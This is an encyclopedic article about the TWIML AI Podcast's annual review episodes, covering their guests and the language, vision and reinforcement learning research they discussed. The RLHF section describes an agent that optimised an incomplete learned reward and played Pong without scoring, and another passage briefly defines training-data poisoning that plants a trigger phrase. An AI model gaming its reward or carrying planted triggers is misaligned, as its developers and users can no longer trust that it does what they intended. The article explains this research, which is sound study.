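# The TWIML AI Podcast's annual AI Rewind and AI Trends episodes

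## What the series is and how it changed from 2018 to 2026

The TWIML AI Podcast is an interview programme about machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which computers learn patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Sam Charrington, a technology analyst, launched it in 2016 as This Week in Machine Learning & AI and still hosts it. Every winter since December 2018, the show has interviewed researchers who review a year's work in their part of the field and say what they expect next. Charrington called these episodes AI Rewind for the years 2018 to 2021, and has called them AI Trends since January 2023. There are 26 known episodes, with 23 different guests. The show returned to the same subfields each year, so the episodes record how specialists judged what was important over time, before anyone knew which results would last.

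### The podcast and its format

Cindy Moehring recounted in The Business Integrity School's *Behind the Buzzwords in Tech with Sam Charrington* that Charrington began as an engineer at AT&T and worked at smaller firms, including Plumtree Software and Appistry, before starting the podcast. Charrington wrote in TWIML's *2020 Reflections* (2020) that the show was close to ten million downloads by the end of that year. The show is still running, and TWIML released episode 786 on 24 November 2026.

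The series is intended for people who work in AI or close to it. Shani Murray, writing about one of the 2023 episodes for the computing school of the University of California, Irvine, called the podcast "targeted at experts" and warned that the conversation might not be an easy introduction for laypeople. Guests can mention papers and methods without explaining them, and the episodes are long enough to cover many. The four interviews for 2020 ran from 68 to 85 minutes, according to TWIML's listing, while most of the show's other episodes that winter lasted less than an hour.

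Charrington opened the first series, in TWIML's *AI Rewind 2018*, by describing a plan to interview "friends of the show" about the year's key developments and look at the year to come. Each episode has one guest and covers one subfield. The plan had hardly changed by the third year, when Charrington promised, in TWIML's *Podcast Series to Binge!*, to cover research and commercial developments on every topic, then predictions. Friends of the show had normally appeared on it before. Simon Osindero of the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind was an exception, introduced in TWIML's *AI Rewind 2018* (2019) as "a new friend of the show".

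### Subfields and terms

The first series had five categories. Machine learning is the broadest and includes the other four to varying degrees. Deep learning is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. These networks are long chains of simple calculations whose numerical settings a computer adjusts until the outputs fit the training examples. Computer vision extracts information from images and video. Natural language processing (NLP) is the study of how computers analyse and produce human language. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by trial and error to choose actions that earn more reward, such as points in a video game. Charrington admitted at the outset that the categories overlapped heavily and that no single interview could cover everything important in any of them.

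Later episodes added other subjects. Work on fairness and AI ethics concerns whom a system harms or leaves out, and what its makers should disclose. Graph machine learning handles data in the form of a network, such as the ties between users of a social platform or the bonds between atoms in a molecule. Causal modelling is meant to separate causes from mere correlations, so that a model can predict the effect of an intervention.

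A few terms recur throughout. A pretrained language model is a network that developers first train to predict missing or next words in a large body of text, and then adapt to other tasks. A large language model (LLM) is a pretrained language model that has billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and can do many tasks from instructions or examples. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a further stage of training. People choose between pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the reward for training the language model. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems used to compare systems. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps, using tools and reacting to the results.

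### The episodes

The table lists every known episode under either name, with the guest's affiliation at the time. A dash marks an affiliation that remains unconfirmed.

| Series | No. | Date | Guest | Affiliation | Subfield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Rewind 2018 | 214 | 24 December 2018 | Jeremy Howard | fast.ai | Deep learning |
| | 215 | 27 December 2018 | Anima Anandkumar | Caltech, NVIDIA | Machine learning |
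| | 216 | 31 December 2018 | Sebastian Ruder | National University of Ireland, Aylien | NLP |
| | 217 | 3 January 2019 | Simon Osindero | DeepMind | RL |
| | 218 | 7 January 2019 | Siddha Ganju | NVIDIA | Computer vision |
| AI Rewind 2019 | 334 | 30 December 2019 | Zachary Lipton | Carnegie Mellon University | Machine learning and deep learning |
| | 335 | 2 January 2020 | Chelsea Finn | Stanford University | RL |
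| | 336 | 6 January 2020 | Timnit Gebru | Google | Fairness and AI ethics |
| | 337 | January 2020 | Nasrin Mostafazadeh | – | NLP |
| | 338 | 9 or 13 January 2020 | Amir Zamir | EPFL | Computer vision |
| AI Rewind 2020 | 443 | 30 December 2020 | Pablo Samuel Castro | Google Brain | RL |
| | 444 | 4 January 2021 | Pavan Turaga | Arizona State University | Computer vision |
| | 445 | 7 January 2021 | Sameer Singh | UC Irvine | NLP |
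| | 446 | 11 January 2021 | Michael Bronstein | Imperial College London, Twitter | Graph machine learning |
| AI Rewind 2021 | 549 | 3 January 2022 | Georgia Gkioxari | Meta AI | Computer vision |
| | 550 | Early 2022 | John Bohannon | Primer AI | NLP |
| | 556 | Early 2022 | Zachary Lipton | Carnegie Mellon University | Machine learning and deep learning |
| | 560 | Early 2022 | Kamyar Azizzadenesheli | Purdue University | RL |
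| AI Trends 2023 | 612 | 16 January 2023 | Sergey Levine | UC Berkeley | RL |
| | 613 | 23 January 2023 | Sameer Singh | UC Irvine, Allen Institute for AI | NLP |
| | 616 | 14 February 2023 | Robert Osazuwa Ness | Microsoft Research | Causal modelling |
| AI Trends 2024 | 665 | Early 2024 | Naila Murray | Meta | Computer vision |
| | 666 | Early 2024 | Thomas Dietterich | Oregon State University | Machine learning and deep learning |
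| | 670 | Early 2024 | Kamyar Azizzadenesheli | NVIDIA | RL |
| AI Trends 2025 | 718 | 10 February 2025 | Victor Dibia | Microsoft Research | Agents |
| AI Trends 2026 | 762 | 26 February 2026 | Sebastian Raschka | Independent | LLMs |

Sources give different dates for Zamir's episode. The show notes (the podcast's page for each episode) in TWIML's *AI Rewind 2019* (2020) are dated 9 January 2020, while Podevcast (2020), a site that republishes podcast feeds, lists 13 January. The later date fits better because the first three episodes of that series came out on a Monday, a Thursday and a Monday. If that pattern held, Mostafazadeh's interview would have come out on Thursday 9 January and Zamir's the following Monday.

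Reinforcement learning appeared most consistently, with an episode in each of the first six winters. Language had an episode in each of the first five, then none under its own name. There was no vision episode in the winter of 2022–23. The general machine learning interview was less regular, and one of its gaps was apparently unplanned. TWIML announced a conversation on machine learning and deep learning in *AI Rewind 2020*, but the fourth and last interview that winter was Bronstein's on graphs, and a dated episode list from TWIML includes no general interview that season.

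TWIML's *AI Rewind 2019* added ethics to the categories, with Gebru, then on Google's Ethical AI team, as the guest. No later episode in either series had ethics as its main topic, although the podcast continued to cover it elsewhere and had Gebru back in April 2022.

### From AI Rewind to AI Trends

When the series changed its name from AI Rewind to AI Trends, it also began to take its number from the year ahead instead of the year under review. AI Rewind 2021 came out in early 2022, and AI Trends 2023 came out in January and February 2023. As a result, no series is labeled 2022, although the show did not miss a winter. AI Trends 2023 covers the events of 2022, including the release of the chatbot ChatGPT that November. Charrington is not known to have explained the change.

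The series combined review and prediction as AI Rewind, and continued to do so after it became AI Trends. Levine's interview in TWIML's *AI Trends 2023* (2023) covered recent developments, including ChatGPT and RLHF, before predictions for 2023. In TWIML's *AI Trends 2026* (2026), Raschka discussed how LLMs had changed over the past year and what was likely to matter in 2026.

The series shrank from five episodes in each of the first two winters to four in each of the next two, three in each of the two after that, and one each in 2025 and 2026. The 2023 count is firm because TWIML's dated list for that year has exactly three episodes with the AI Trends title. The counts for 2025 and 2026 are less firm because the podcast's own lists of series are unreliable. One version leaves out both AI Rewind 2021 and AI Trends 2025, which certainly exist, so another episode could have been missed too.

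Some of the shrinkage may also be due to similar episodes not being labelled as part of the series. On 30 January 2023, between two AI Trends interviews, the show ran a conversation without that label in which Anandkumar, a guest of the first series, discussed how LLMs and generative AI were changing science. TWIML's *Intelligent Robots in 2026* (2026), published on 8 January 2026, also lacked the label. In it, Nikita Rudin of Flexion Robotics described the gap between what robots could do and what full autonomy would require. Such interviews are close in purpose to the labelled ones, so judging the show's coverage of a subfield by the table alone will underestimate it.

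The series still lost breadth. Five specialists can each discuss a field they know well, while a single guest speaking about agents or LLMs touches on several of those fields but reviews none in full. The episodes' subjects had begun to overlap before the series shrank to one guest. In TWIML's *AI Trends 2023* (2023), Ness, whose subject was causality, also discussed its possible effect on LLMs and the recent uses of ChatGPT and Bing Search.

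### What the record can prove

Recordings of the episodes survive, and those from AI Rewind 2020 onward probably exist in both audio and video. Charrington did a first video interview in April 2020 and by December could not remember the last audio-only one. The written record is usually the show notes, which have a one-paragraph summary and, for most episodes, a list of papers and links. Transcripts are rare. The podcast app Metacast offers one for Dibia's interview in *AI Trends 2025*, but the podcast's own page for that episode has none.

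Episode summaries are good evidence of the topics discussed, but not of the opinions expressed. The summary of Ruder's interview in TWIML's *AI Rewind 2018* (2018) mentions "Sebastian's predictions for the new year" without giving any of them, so it shows that Ruder made predictions in December 2018 but can't be used to score them.

The reading lists are more specific, but it is easier to read too much into them. Six of the twelve entries on Ruder's list are papers. The rest include an earlier TWIML interview with Ruder, Google's search tool for datasets, and Aylien, the company where Ruder was working. Dibia's list in TWIML's *AI Trends 2025* (2025) includes three earlier episodes of the podcast and AutoGen, a framework for building agents made by Microsoft, Dibia's employer. A paper's place on such a list shows that somebody selected it for the page, but one has to check the recording to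 learn whether the guest praised it, criticised it or mentioned it in passing.

The episode pages sometimes give conflicting affiliations for a guest. The guest card on Ruder's page lists DeepMind, evidently a later job, while the summary lists the National University of Ireland and Aylien. On the page for TWIML's *AI Rewind 2019* (2020), Gebru's card lists Stanford and the summary lists Google. Episodes can also be published well after they were recorded. Charrington interviewed Gebru at NeurIPS, a large annual machine learning conference, some weeks before her episode came out. Such a delay matters when a forecast depends on a result from late December.

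Each subfield had one guest, so the episodes record one specialist's view of the year rather than a survey of the field. That specialist's employer often had work of its own that could be picked as a highlight. Agreement between two guests in different years is also weaker evidence than agreement between two people asked the same question at the same time.

Checking old forecasts is also clearly not a regular part of the format. In his announcements, Charrington promises a review of the past year and predictions for the next, but doesn't mention scoring the previous set. Lipton, Singh and Azizzadenesheli each came back to the same subfield, but two winters later, so no guest returned the very next year to review their predictions. Singh's return, in January 2023, is the best documented. Murray's account of that interview covers its main topics, commercial developments and Singh's predictions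 for 2023, but doesn't mention the predictions of January 2021. The two may have discussed them anyway, since a short account leaves out most of a long conversation.

By contrast, the Super Data Science Podcast brought back the same forecaster for a fourth annual episode in *2025 AI and Data Science Predictions, with Sadie St. Lawrence* (2024). The host, Jon Krohn, and St. Lawrence, the founder of the non-profit Women in Data, reviewed the trends of 2024 before turning to 2025. Because she returns each December, listeners can compare one year's forecast with the next year's review and hear her explain the difference. TWIML listeners need sources outside the programme to compare its forecasts with what happened. However, St. Lawrence alone covers all of AI and data science, whereas TWIML had four or five specialists in its fuller years.

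## The language episodes, from BERT to ChatGPT

The show reviewed natural language processing every winter from December 2018 to January 2023. When the first of these episodes aired, researchers had just learned to pretrain one network on ordinary text and adapt it to many tasks, and by the last, the public was using ChatGPT. The guests were Sebastian Ruder, Nasrin Mostafazadeh, Sameer Singh, John Bohannon and then Singh again. Their selections reflect the growth of pretrained models and a suspicion that benchmarks made those models look better than they were.

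### Ruder on 2018

In his own post reviewing the year, *10 Exciting Ideas of 2018 in NLP* (2018), Ruder called the use of pretrained language models "probably the most significant NLP trend this year". The post covers much of the same work as the reading list on TWIML's page for his episode, including the models ELMo and BERT.

Most earlier systems gave each word one fixed list of numbers, so "bank" had the same representation in a sentence about rivers as in one about money. *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) introduced ELMo, whose representations depend on the whole sentence. The team trained a pair of language models on about 30 million sentences. One reads forwards, predicting each next word, and the other reads backwards, predicting each previous word. Together they produce three layers of numbers for every word, h₀, h₁ and h₂, which ELMo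 combines as γ(s₀h₀ + s₁h₁ + s₂h₂). The weights s add up to one, and γ scales the result. A system built for a particular task learns the weights and γ, while the pretrained network stays frozen. Adding ELMo gave the best results yet on all six tasks the team tried. On SQuAD, a reading test, the F1 score (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) rose from 81.1 to 85.8.

Google's BERT fills a gap in a text using the words on both sides at once. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) picked 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random and trained the network to recover them from the surrounding text. They replaced only 80% of the picked tokens with a blank marker, because the marker would never appear in later use. They swapped another 10% for random tokens and left the rest unchanged. The network also had to judge whether one passage followed another in the original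 text, which was true for half the pairs. The training text was 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. To adapt BERT to a task, a developer adds one small output layer and continues training the entire network on labelled examples, a step known as fine-tuning. For every result in the paper, fine-tuning the pretrained model took at most an hour on a single Google AI chip.

SWAG, a commonsense test on Ruder's list, shows how quickly the new method changed the scores. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) built it from pairs of consecutive video captions, and systems have to choose what happens next from four endings. In one question a woman takes a seat at a piano on stage, and the right answer is that she nervously sets her fingers on the keys. A language model wrote the wrong endings, and the team kept those that simple classifiers could not tell from real ones by their style.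 In August 2018, the best system they tried, which used ELMo, scored 59.2%, compared with 88% for five people voting together. BERT scored 86.3% that October.

Ruder wrote that SWAG "was solved unexpectedly quickly". BERT beat the one expert the SWAG team had tested, who scored 85%, by about one point. But the human scores came from only 100 questions, so a gap that small means little.

In *HellaSwag* (2019), Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues investigated how BERT had done it. When they removed the opening caption and showed BERT only the four endings, it still chose correctly 74.8% of the time, compared with 86.7% with the caption. When they also scrambled the words of each ending, it scored 60.4%, still above the best earlier system's score with the caption and unscrambled endings. They concluded that BERT had mostly learned to recognise the style of machine-written endings, and called such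 models "rapid surface learners". Their replacement test used a better text generator to write the wrong endings and BERT to filter out the easy ones. The table compares accuracy on the two tests, where guessing would score 25%.

| System | SWAG | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier system, with ELMo | 59.2% | 33.3% |
| OpenAI's first GPT | 78.0% | 41.7% |
| BERT, larger version | 86.3% | 47.3% |
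| Five people voting | 88.0% | 95.6% |

The three systems ranked in the same order on both tests, even though the second was designed to make BERT fail. Pretraining was therefore a real advance, but BERT fell far short of human common sense.

*A Technical Overview of AI & ML (NLP, Computer Vision, Reinforcement Learning)*, Dar's article for the site Analytics Vidhya, quotes three of Ruder's forecasts for 2019, which may differ from the predictions he made on the show. He expected pretrained models to become so common that leading systems would rarely do without them, and he was right. *Natural Language Processing Models Get Literate*, a review of 2019 from the education company deeplearning.ai, describes models from Baidu, Facebook, Google Brain and others that each led the benchmarks for a time, many of them using BERT's two-directional approach. This was also the safest of the three forecasts,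 because the trend was well under way and Ruder had already designed an early pretrained model, ULMFiT, with Jeremy Howard, the series' first guest.

Ruder also expected more work across languages, including deep pretrained models that covered several at once. In November 2019, Facebook published XLM-R, a model trained on 100 languages. The reading list for Bohannon's episode two years later included a speech model for 128 languages and the first multilingual system to win WMT, the field's main translation contest. Ruder also predicted that developers would combine pretrained representations, each with its own specialised information, to suit the task. Of his forecasts, this one matched later events least well, because the models that dominated the next four reviews were general ones that developers adapted with more training or a different prompt.

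### Mostafazadeh on 2019

Mostafazadeh was a research scientist at the company Elemental Cognition when Charrington interviewed her. According to TWIML's summary, they discussed how large pretrained models had transformed NLP research, as well as interpretability, ethics and bias. She had first-hand experience of flawed tests, having helped create the Story Cloze Test, which involves identifying the sensible ending to a short story. The list includes that test, followed by a paper on the biases in its endings.

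The list also has a careful study of a model getting good marks by bad methods. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, examined natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They suspected that models relied on three shortcuts:

- If the second sentence uses only words from the first, accept it. This leads from "The doctor was paid by the actor" to "The doctor paid the actor", which is wrong.
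- If the second sentence is an unbroken run of words from the first, accept it. This leads from "The doctor near the actor danced" to "The actor danced".
- If the second sentence is a complete clause within the first, accept it. This leads from "If the artist slept, the actor ran" to "The artist slept".

The team wrote 30 sentence templates, half for cases where a shortcut works and half for cases where it fails, and generated 1,000 examples from each. They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, a standard collection for the task, and it scored 84% on the usual test. On the new examples, it was right at least 95% of the time when a shortcut gave the correct answer. When the shortcuts failed, its accuracy fell to 16% for shared words, 4% for runs of words and 16% for clauses, while guessing would score 50%. It misjudged every passive sentence like the one about the doctor.

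The new examples were harder for people too. Crowdworkers averaged 76% and linguists 97%. But the crowdworkers did equally well whether or not the shortcuts worked, so they were evidently making a different kind of mistake from the models.

McCoy and colleagues traced much of the problem to the training data. MNLI had 2,158 examples that supported the shared-words shortcut and only 261 that contradicted it, so training did little to discourage the shortcut. When they added 30,000 examples built from the new test's templates to the training set, BERT's accuracy on that test rose to almost 100%. But when they left one kind of passive sentence out of the added examples, BERT failed on every sentence of that kind. The extra training had taught it to avoid particular mistakes, but not to recognize in general who did what to whom.

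Her list includes two other disputes from 2019. One was about the energy needed to train language models, which Emma Strubell and colleagues had studied in a paper and Strubell had discussed in an earlier TWIML interview. The other was about GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February and at first withheld as too dangerous. OpenAI released the full model in November, and no flood of fake news followed, according to *Natural Language Processing Models Get Literate*. That outcome weakens the case for withholding GPT-2, but a few weeks of full access could not show what better generators would do.

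### Singh on 2020

Singh divided the following year, when language models grew most sharply, into four topics. TWIML's summary lists them as massive language modeling, fundamental problems with language models, practical vulnerabilities and evaluation. The reading list appears to follow the same order. It begins with GPT-3 and with papers on scaling and on handling longer texts, a problem that Ruder had also discussed. *Climbing towards NLU*, by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, comes next and argues that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. The vulnerabilities include toxic output and poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a model or its training data so that a chosen phrase later triggers a wrong answer. The papers on evaluation come last.

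GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, about 500 times as many as the larger version of BERT. Its architecture was almost the same as GPT-2's, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains, and OpenAI pretrained it on 300 billion tokens. The bigger change was that a user could describe a task in the prompt without changing the model, whereas fine-tuning BERT produces a separate model for every task.

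*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, compared three kinds of prompt. A zero-shot prompt has only an instruction, a one-shot prompt adds one example, and a few-shot prompt has as many examples as will fit in the model's context window, typically 10 to 100. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates few-shot prompting with translation. The user types several Chinese words, each with its English equivalent, and then a new Chinese word on its own. The model continues the pattern by translating the new word. Its parameters don't change, so it retains nothing from the examples once the prompt is gone.

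On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, GPT-3's F1 score was 81.5 with no examples, 84.0 with one and 85.0 with several, so most of its ability evidently did not depend on examples. Across 42 benchmarks, however, scores with several examples rose faster with model size than scores with none, so larger models were better at using examples. GPT-3 sometimes matched or beat the best fine-tuned systems, but it did poorly on some tasks.

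Nobody had explicitly trained GPT-3 to learn from examples in its prompt. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposed an explanation. To predict the next word well in a long document, a model has to infer something that runs through the whole document, such as its subject or format. Given a series of examples, the model likewise infers what they have in common and applies it to the next case. The team built a small artificial dataset of documents with such hidden themes, and two different types of network trained on it learned from examples in their prompts. As with real models, the order of the examples mattered, and in some cases no examples worked better than a few. The experiment showed that this mechanism could produce in-context learning, at least on a small scale, but it was still not known whether GPT-3 worked that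 way.

### Bohannon on 2021

Bohannon, director of science at Primer AI, made the boldest general claims of the five reviews. According to TWIML's *AI Rewind 2021* (2022), his main conclusions were that NLP had moved "back into the incremental phase of the science" and that it was "eating" the rest of machine learning.

His reading list supports the first claim for 2021. Much of it covers bigger models or counterparts to GPT-3 in other languages, including Yuan 1.0 in Chinese, a Korean model from Naver, and Wu Dao 2.0, which has 1.75 trillion parameters. These projects extended a method that OpenAI had already demonstrated.

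ChatGPT, released in November 2022, relied mostly on known techniques. It was a large language model that OpenAI had trained further with RLHF, and OpenAI had already used human feedback to improve summaries. Bohannon's list included OpenAI's post about that work, *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback*, and a paper on scratchpads, which let a model write out intermediate calculations. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) identifies scratchpads as a forerunner of chain-of-thought prompting, the research result that came first on Singh's list a year later.

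Bohannon was right that the methods were incremental, but a series of known steps can add up to something new. ChatGPT turned a research tool into a product that anyone could talk to, and chain-of-thought prompting improved reasoning only in models that were large enough. Anyone who expected incremental research to have incremental effects would have been badly surprised by the end of 2022.

The second claim has held up better. Bohannon's list includes DALL·E, which makes pictures from written descriptions, XLS-R for speech, and Florence and FLAVA, which connect images with language. By January 2023, Singh's list included language models for tables of data and for mathematics. But "eating" overstates how one-sided the exchange was. GLIDE, another image generator on Bohannon's list, takes instructions in text but generates images with diffusion, a technique from outside NLP that turns random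 noise into a picture step by step.

The conversation also covered the future of multilingual NLP and potential uses for the many new text generators. The summary gives no precise forecasts, but both subjects grew quickly. A year later, Singh's list included BLOOM, a multilingual model built by an international research project, and commercial writing and coding assistants such as Jasper, Notion AI and GitHub Copilot.

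### Singh on 2022

Singh returned less than two months after the release of ChatGPT. TWIML's summary begins with ChatGPT, but the first research theme on the reading list was getting language models to reason in steps. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) did this by adding reasoning steps to the examples in a prompt.

One of their examples is a word problem. Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three balls each. How many does he have now? An ordinary few-shot prompt would give the question and the answer, 11. A chain-of-thought prompt also includes the working: Roger started with five, two cans of three make six, and five plus six is 11. After a few such examples, the model writes out its own working for a new problem before giving the answer, so each step can draw on the ones before it.

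The team tested three language models on arithmetic, common sense and symbol manipulation. With just eight worked examples, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM achieved the best result yet on GSM8K, a benchmark of mathematical word problems. It beat a fine-tuned version of GPT-3 that used a second model to check its solutions. Other researchers found that the examples were not always necessary. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), adding "Let's think step by step" could be enough to make a model show its working. Later reasoning models learned in training to produce such steps without being asked.

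Some other papers on Singh's list broke a complex question into simpler ones for the model to answer in turn. Others had the model write a short program and left the arithmetic to the computer, which avoids the mistakes a language model can make when it calculates in words.

In his own summary of the interview, which Murray quoted, Singh put less weight on ChatGPT than the episode's title did. He named the growing reliance of language models on "clean" pretraining data and on supervised data, meaning examples that people have paired with the right answers. In a paper on the same list, Yasaman Razeghi, Singh and others found that a model answered reasoning questions more accurately when the terms in them had appeared more often in its training text, which is one reason to care what is in the data. The correlation shows that familiarity helps, which makes a high score hard to interpret. It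 can't show that memory explains the whole score, so UC Irvine's *NLP benchmarks ML DevOps interoperability with Yasaman Razeghi and Prof Sameer Singh* (2022) goes too far when it presents the finding as proof that models do well on such questions only because they memorise the dataset.

The interview also covered what the show notes call the Galactica "debacle". Galactica was Meta's language model for science. Meta opened a public demo in November 2022 and took it down three days later, after scientists showed that it could produce false text that looked authoritative, a failing known as hallucination. ChatGPT, which had the same failing, came out later that month and stayed online. Singh complained that ChatGPT's marketing had not explained how it worked, and said users needed to understand what such a system could not do. He also compared ChatGPT to a chameleon, but Murray refers readers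 to the recording for the reason.

The written summaries mention that Singh made predictions for 2023 but don't list them. The show notes do call the combination of language models and web search "impending", and Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine on 7 February, 15 days after the episode came out. But Perplexity, You.com and Neeva, all on Singh's list, were already combining the two, so this was more an observation about the market than a daring forecast.

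### Benchmarks that wear out

All five reading lists include work on testing language models, and the proposals for improving those tests changed over time. HellaSwag proposed that benchmarks evolve along with the models, with a harder version whenever models solved the old one. In March 2023, less than four years after HellaSwag was published, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 95.3% on it, about the same as people. Singh's list for 2020 included CheckList, which he co-wrote and which tests one ability at a time with many small variations, as engineers test software. It also included contrast sets, in which experts alter an existing question just enough to change its answer. A model that relies on a shortcut will tend to miss the change. Bohannon's list included Dynabench, where people write new questions that the current models get wrong.

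Most of these remedies target shortcuts. They offer less protection when a model has already seen the test in training, which became more likely as developers trained on more of the web. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems for AI systems to fix, had lost its value, as the research group Epoch AI recounted in "SWE-bench Verified" (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which lowers them. A published score might therefore be too high or too low.

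## The reinforcement learning and computer vision episodes

Bohannon's claim that NLP was "eating" the rest of machine learning fits reinforcement learning and computer vision fairly well. In January 2019, neither subfield's reading list included a pretrained language model. By early 2024, both lists included Voyager, a program that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to play Minecraft. In between, the RL guests mostly discussed games and robots, while much of the vision work was about 3D scenes.

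### Games with rare rewards

An RL agent starts by acting more or less at random and repeats whatever earns points. This works badly when points are rare, and several papers on the list for Osindero's episode tackle that problem in old Atari games. The best-known case is Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must cross rooms full of platforms and enemies to collect keys and other items. The first points come after about 100 steps. With 18 possible joystick actions at each step, there are 18¹⁰⁰ ways to play those steps, so random play almost never reaches a reward.

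Aytar, Pfaff and colleagues (2018) got around this in *Playing hard exploration games by watching YouTube* by letting the agent follow a human player. They worked at DeepMind, as Osindero did. Earlier imitation systems needed the player's exact actions and rewards, recorded in the agent's own version of the game. YouTube videos lack that record, and their colours, size and on-screen clutter differ from what the agent sees.

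The team therefore first trained a network to match moments of play across different videos, using three videos for each game. The network had to predict how far apart two frames were, choosing from six ranges, the shortest being zero frames and the longest 21–200. It also had to predict the distance between a frame and a snippet of sound, because Atari games make noises when something important happens, such as when the player jumps or collects an item. Both tasks depend on details like the player's position, and differences in colour or screen size don't help with either.

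In the second stage, the team placed a checkpoint every 16 frames in a single video. The agent earned 0.5 points whenever its screen was similar enough to one of the next two checkpoints. Rewards that had been rare became frequent, so a standard RL algorithm could learn from them. The table gives average scores over 200 games for the best version of the agent.

| Player | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall! | Private Eye |
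|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow, no demonstrations | 384 | 0 | 4,234 |
| Ape-X, no demonstrations | 2,500 | −1 | 50 |
| DQfD, recorded demonstrations | 4,660 | 57 | 42,457 |
| Average human | 4,743 | 6,464 | 69,571 |
| YouTube checkpoints only | 37,233 | 54,912 | 98,213 |
| Checkpoints and game score | 58,175 | 76,813 | 98,763 |

The average human score is fairly easy to beat, though. Aytar and colleagues list scores for their videos as high as 242,900 in Montezuma's Revenge, 114,000 in Pitfall! and 101,800 in Private Eye, all above the agent's averages. The agent also had little need to explore, since a person had already found the route. The result is better evidence that a machine can learn from ordinary video than that it can find rare rewards by itself. Another paper on TWIML's list, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, addressed the harder problem of finding such rewards by rewarding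 an agent for reaching unfamiliar screens.

### Robots, models and evaluation

Exploration was still a theme a year later, when Finn discussed it alongside model-based RL. A model-based agent learns to predict what its actions will do, then uses the predictions to plan. TWIML's list for the episode includes a robot hand that solved a Rubik's cube and DeepMind's work on mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi with a learned model. It also includes many software libraries and practice environments, such as MineRL, which is set in Minecraft.

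Castro's themes for 2020 were how agents represent what they observe, how to understand and evaluate deep RL, and how to use it in the real world. TWIML's list of papers includes one on measuring the reliability of RL algorithms and another on how much implementation details matter. Singh's language episode that same winter also emphasized evaluation, so doubts about published scores were present in both RL and NLP.

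According to TWIML's summary, Azizzadenesheli argued in February 2022 that RL only seemed to be slowing down because vision and language were getting all the attention. The reading list gives this some support, with work on drones that fly fast through natural surroundings and four-legged robots that walk over difficult ground. Both are examples of the convergence with robotics and control theory that he described. He also expected self-supervised learning, in which a system makes its own training signal from unlabelled data, to become more important in RL.

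But none of the papers on his list was about language models. Bohannon's NLP list that winter included OpenAI's use of human feedback to improve summaries, which was also reinforcement learning. Within a year, the technique had become the most famous application of RL. Dividing the review by subfield made it easy for the RL episode to omit a development that began where RL overlapped with another field.

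### Levine and learning from preferences

The title of Levine's January 2023 episode lists RLHF first. A listener's notes on the TWIML interview include a short automatic transcript, which has errors and does not name the speakers. In it, the guest, evidently Levine, describes learning from human preferences as an old idea and credits Paul Christiano with its modern form. He compares the method to an eye exam, in which the optometrist keeps asking which of two options is better.

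Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. The procedure has three parts:

1. The agent acts, and a person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one.
2. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each clip a score r that predicts people's choices.
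3. An RL algorithm trains the agent to earn high scores from the reward model.

All three ran at the same time, so people kept judging new behaviour as the agent changed. For a chatbot, people judge written answers to the same prompt instead of clips.

The reward model turns scores into predictions with a formula. For two outputs A and B, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

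Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If A's score is higher by 1, the probability is about 73%, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every score would not change the probabilities. Chess ratings work in much the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings giving the odds that one will beat the other.

Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made more probable. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the chosen output. If the model gave A a probability of 73%, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if the person picks B. The larger penalty shifts the scores more strongly in B's favour. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so that a careless click would not distort the scores too much.

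In the transcript, Levine connects this to the theory of rational choice. Someone who prefers bananas to apples and apples to oranges should also prefer bananas to oranges. If preferences are consistent in this way, a numerical scale can represent them, and a reward is such a scale. The formula allows for occasional inconsistency because it predicts probabilities. However, no set of scores can represent the preferences of someone who reliably prefers bananas to apples, apples to oranges and oranges to bananas.

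Christiano and colleagues used 700 human comparisons per task to nearly match ordinary RL, which had access to the true reward, on all eight simulated robotics tasks. The results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons each. The agent did better than ordinary RL in the driving game Enduro, where people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars, but never got beyond the first level of Q*bert. The most convincing demonstration was a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. People could recognise a backflip even though nobody had a good formula for one, and the robot learned it from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour.

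In the 2017 experiments, when the team collected comparisons only at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to play Pong without losing points but also without scoring any, which led to very long rallies. The reward model had captured only part of the goal, and the agent optimised that part. Collecting new comparisons during training reduced the problem, but a learned reward is always an approximation of what people want.

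Levine thought that pleasing people was too narrow an aim for RL. In *Offline RL and Large Language Models*, an undated essay from soon after ChatGPT's release, he pointed out that ChatGPT almost never asked clarifying questions. An agent that pursued a goal over a whole conversation would have a reason to ask them. He proposed training such agents with offline RL, which learns from records of past behaviour without new trials. His example is technical support, where one expert is good at calming angry customers and another knows about display drivers. Copying either expert would reproduce that expert's weaknesses, but offline RL could combine the useful parts of both records and solve a case that neither had solved.

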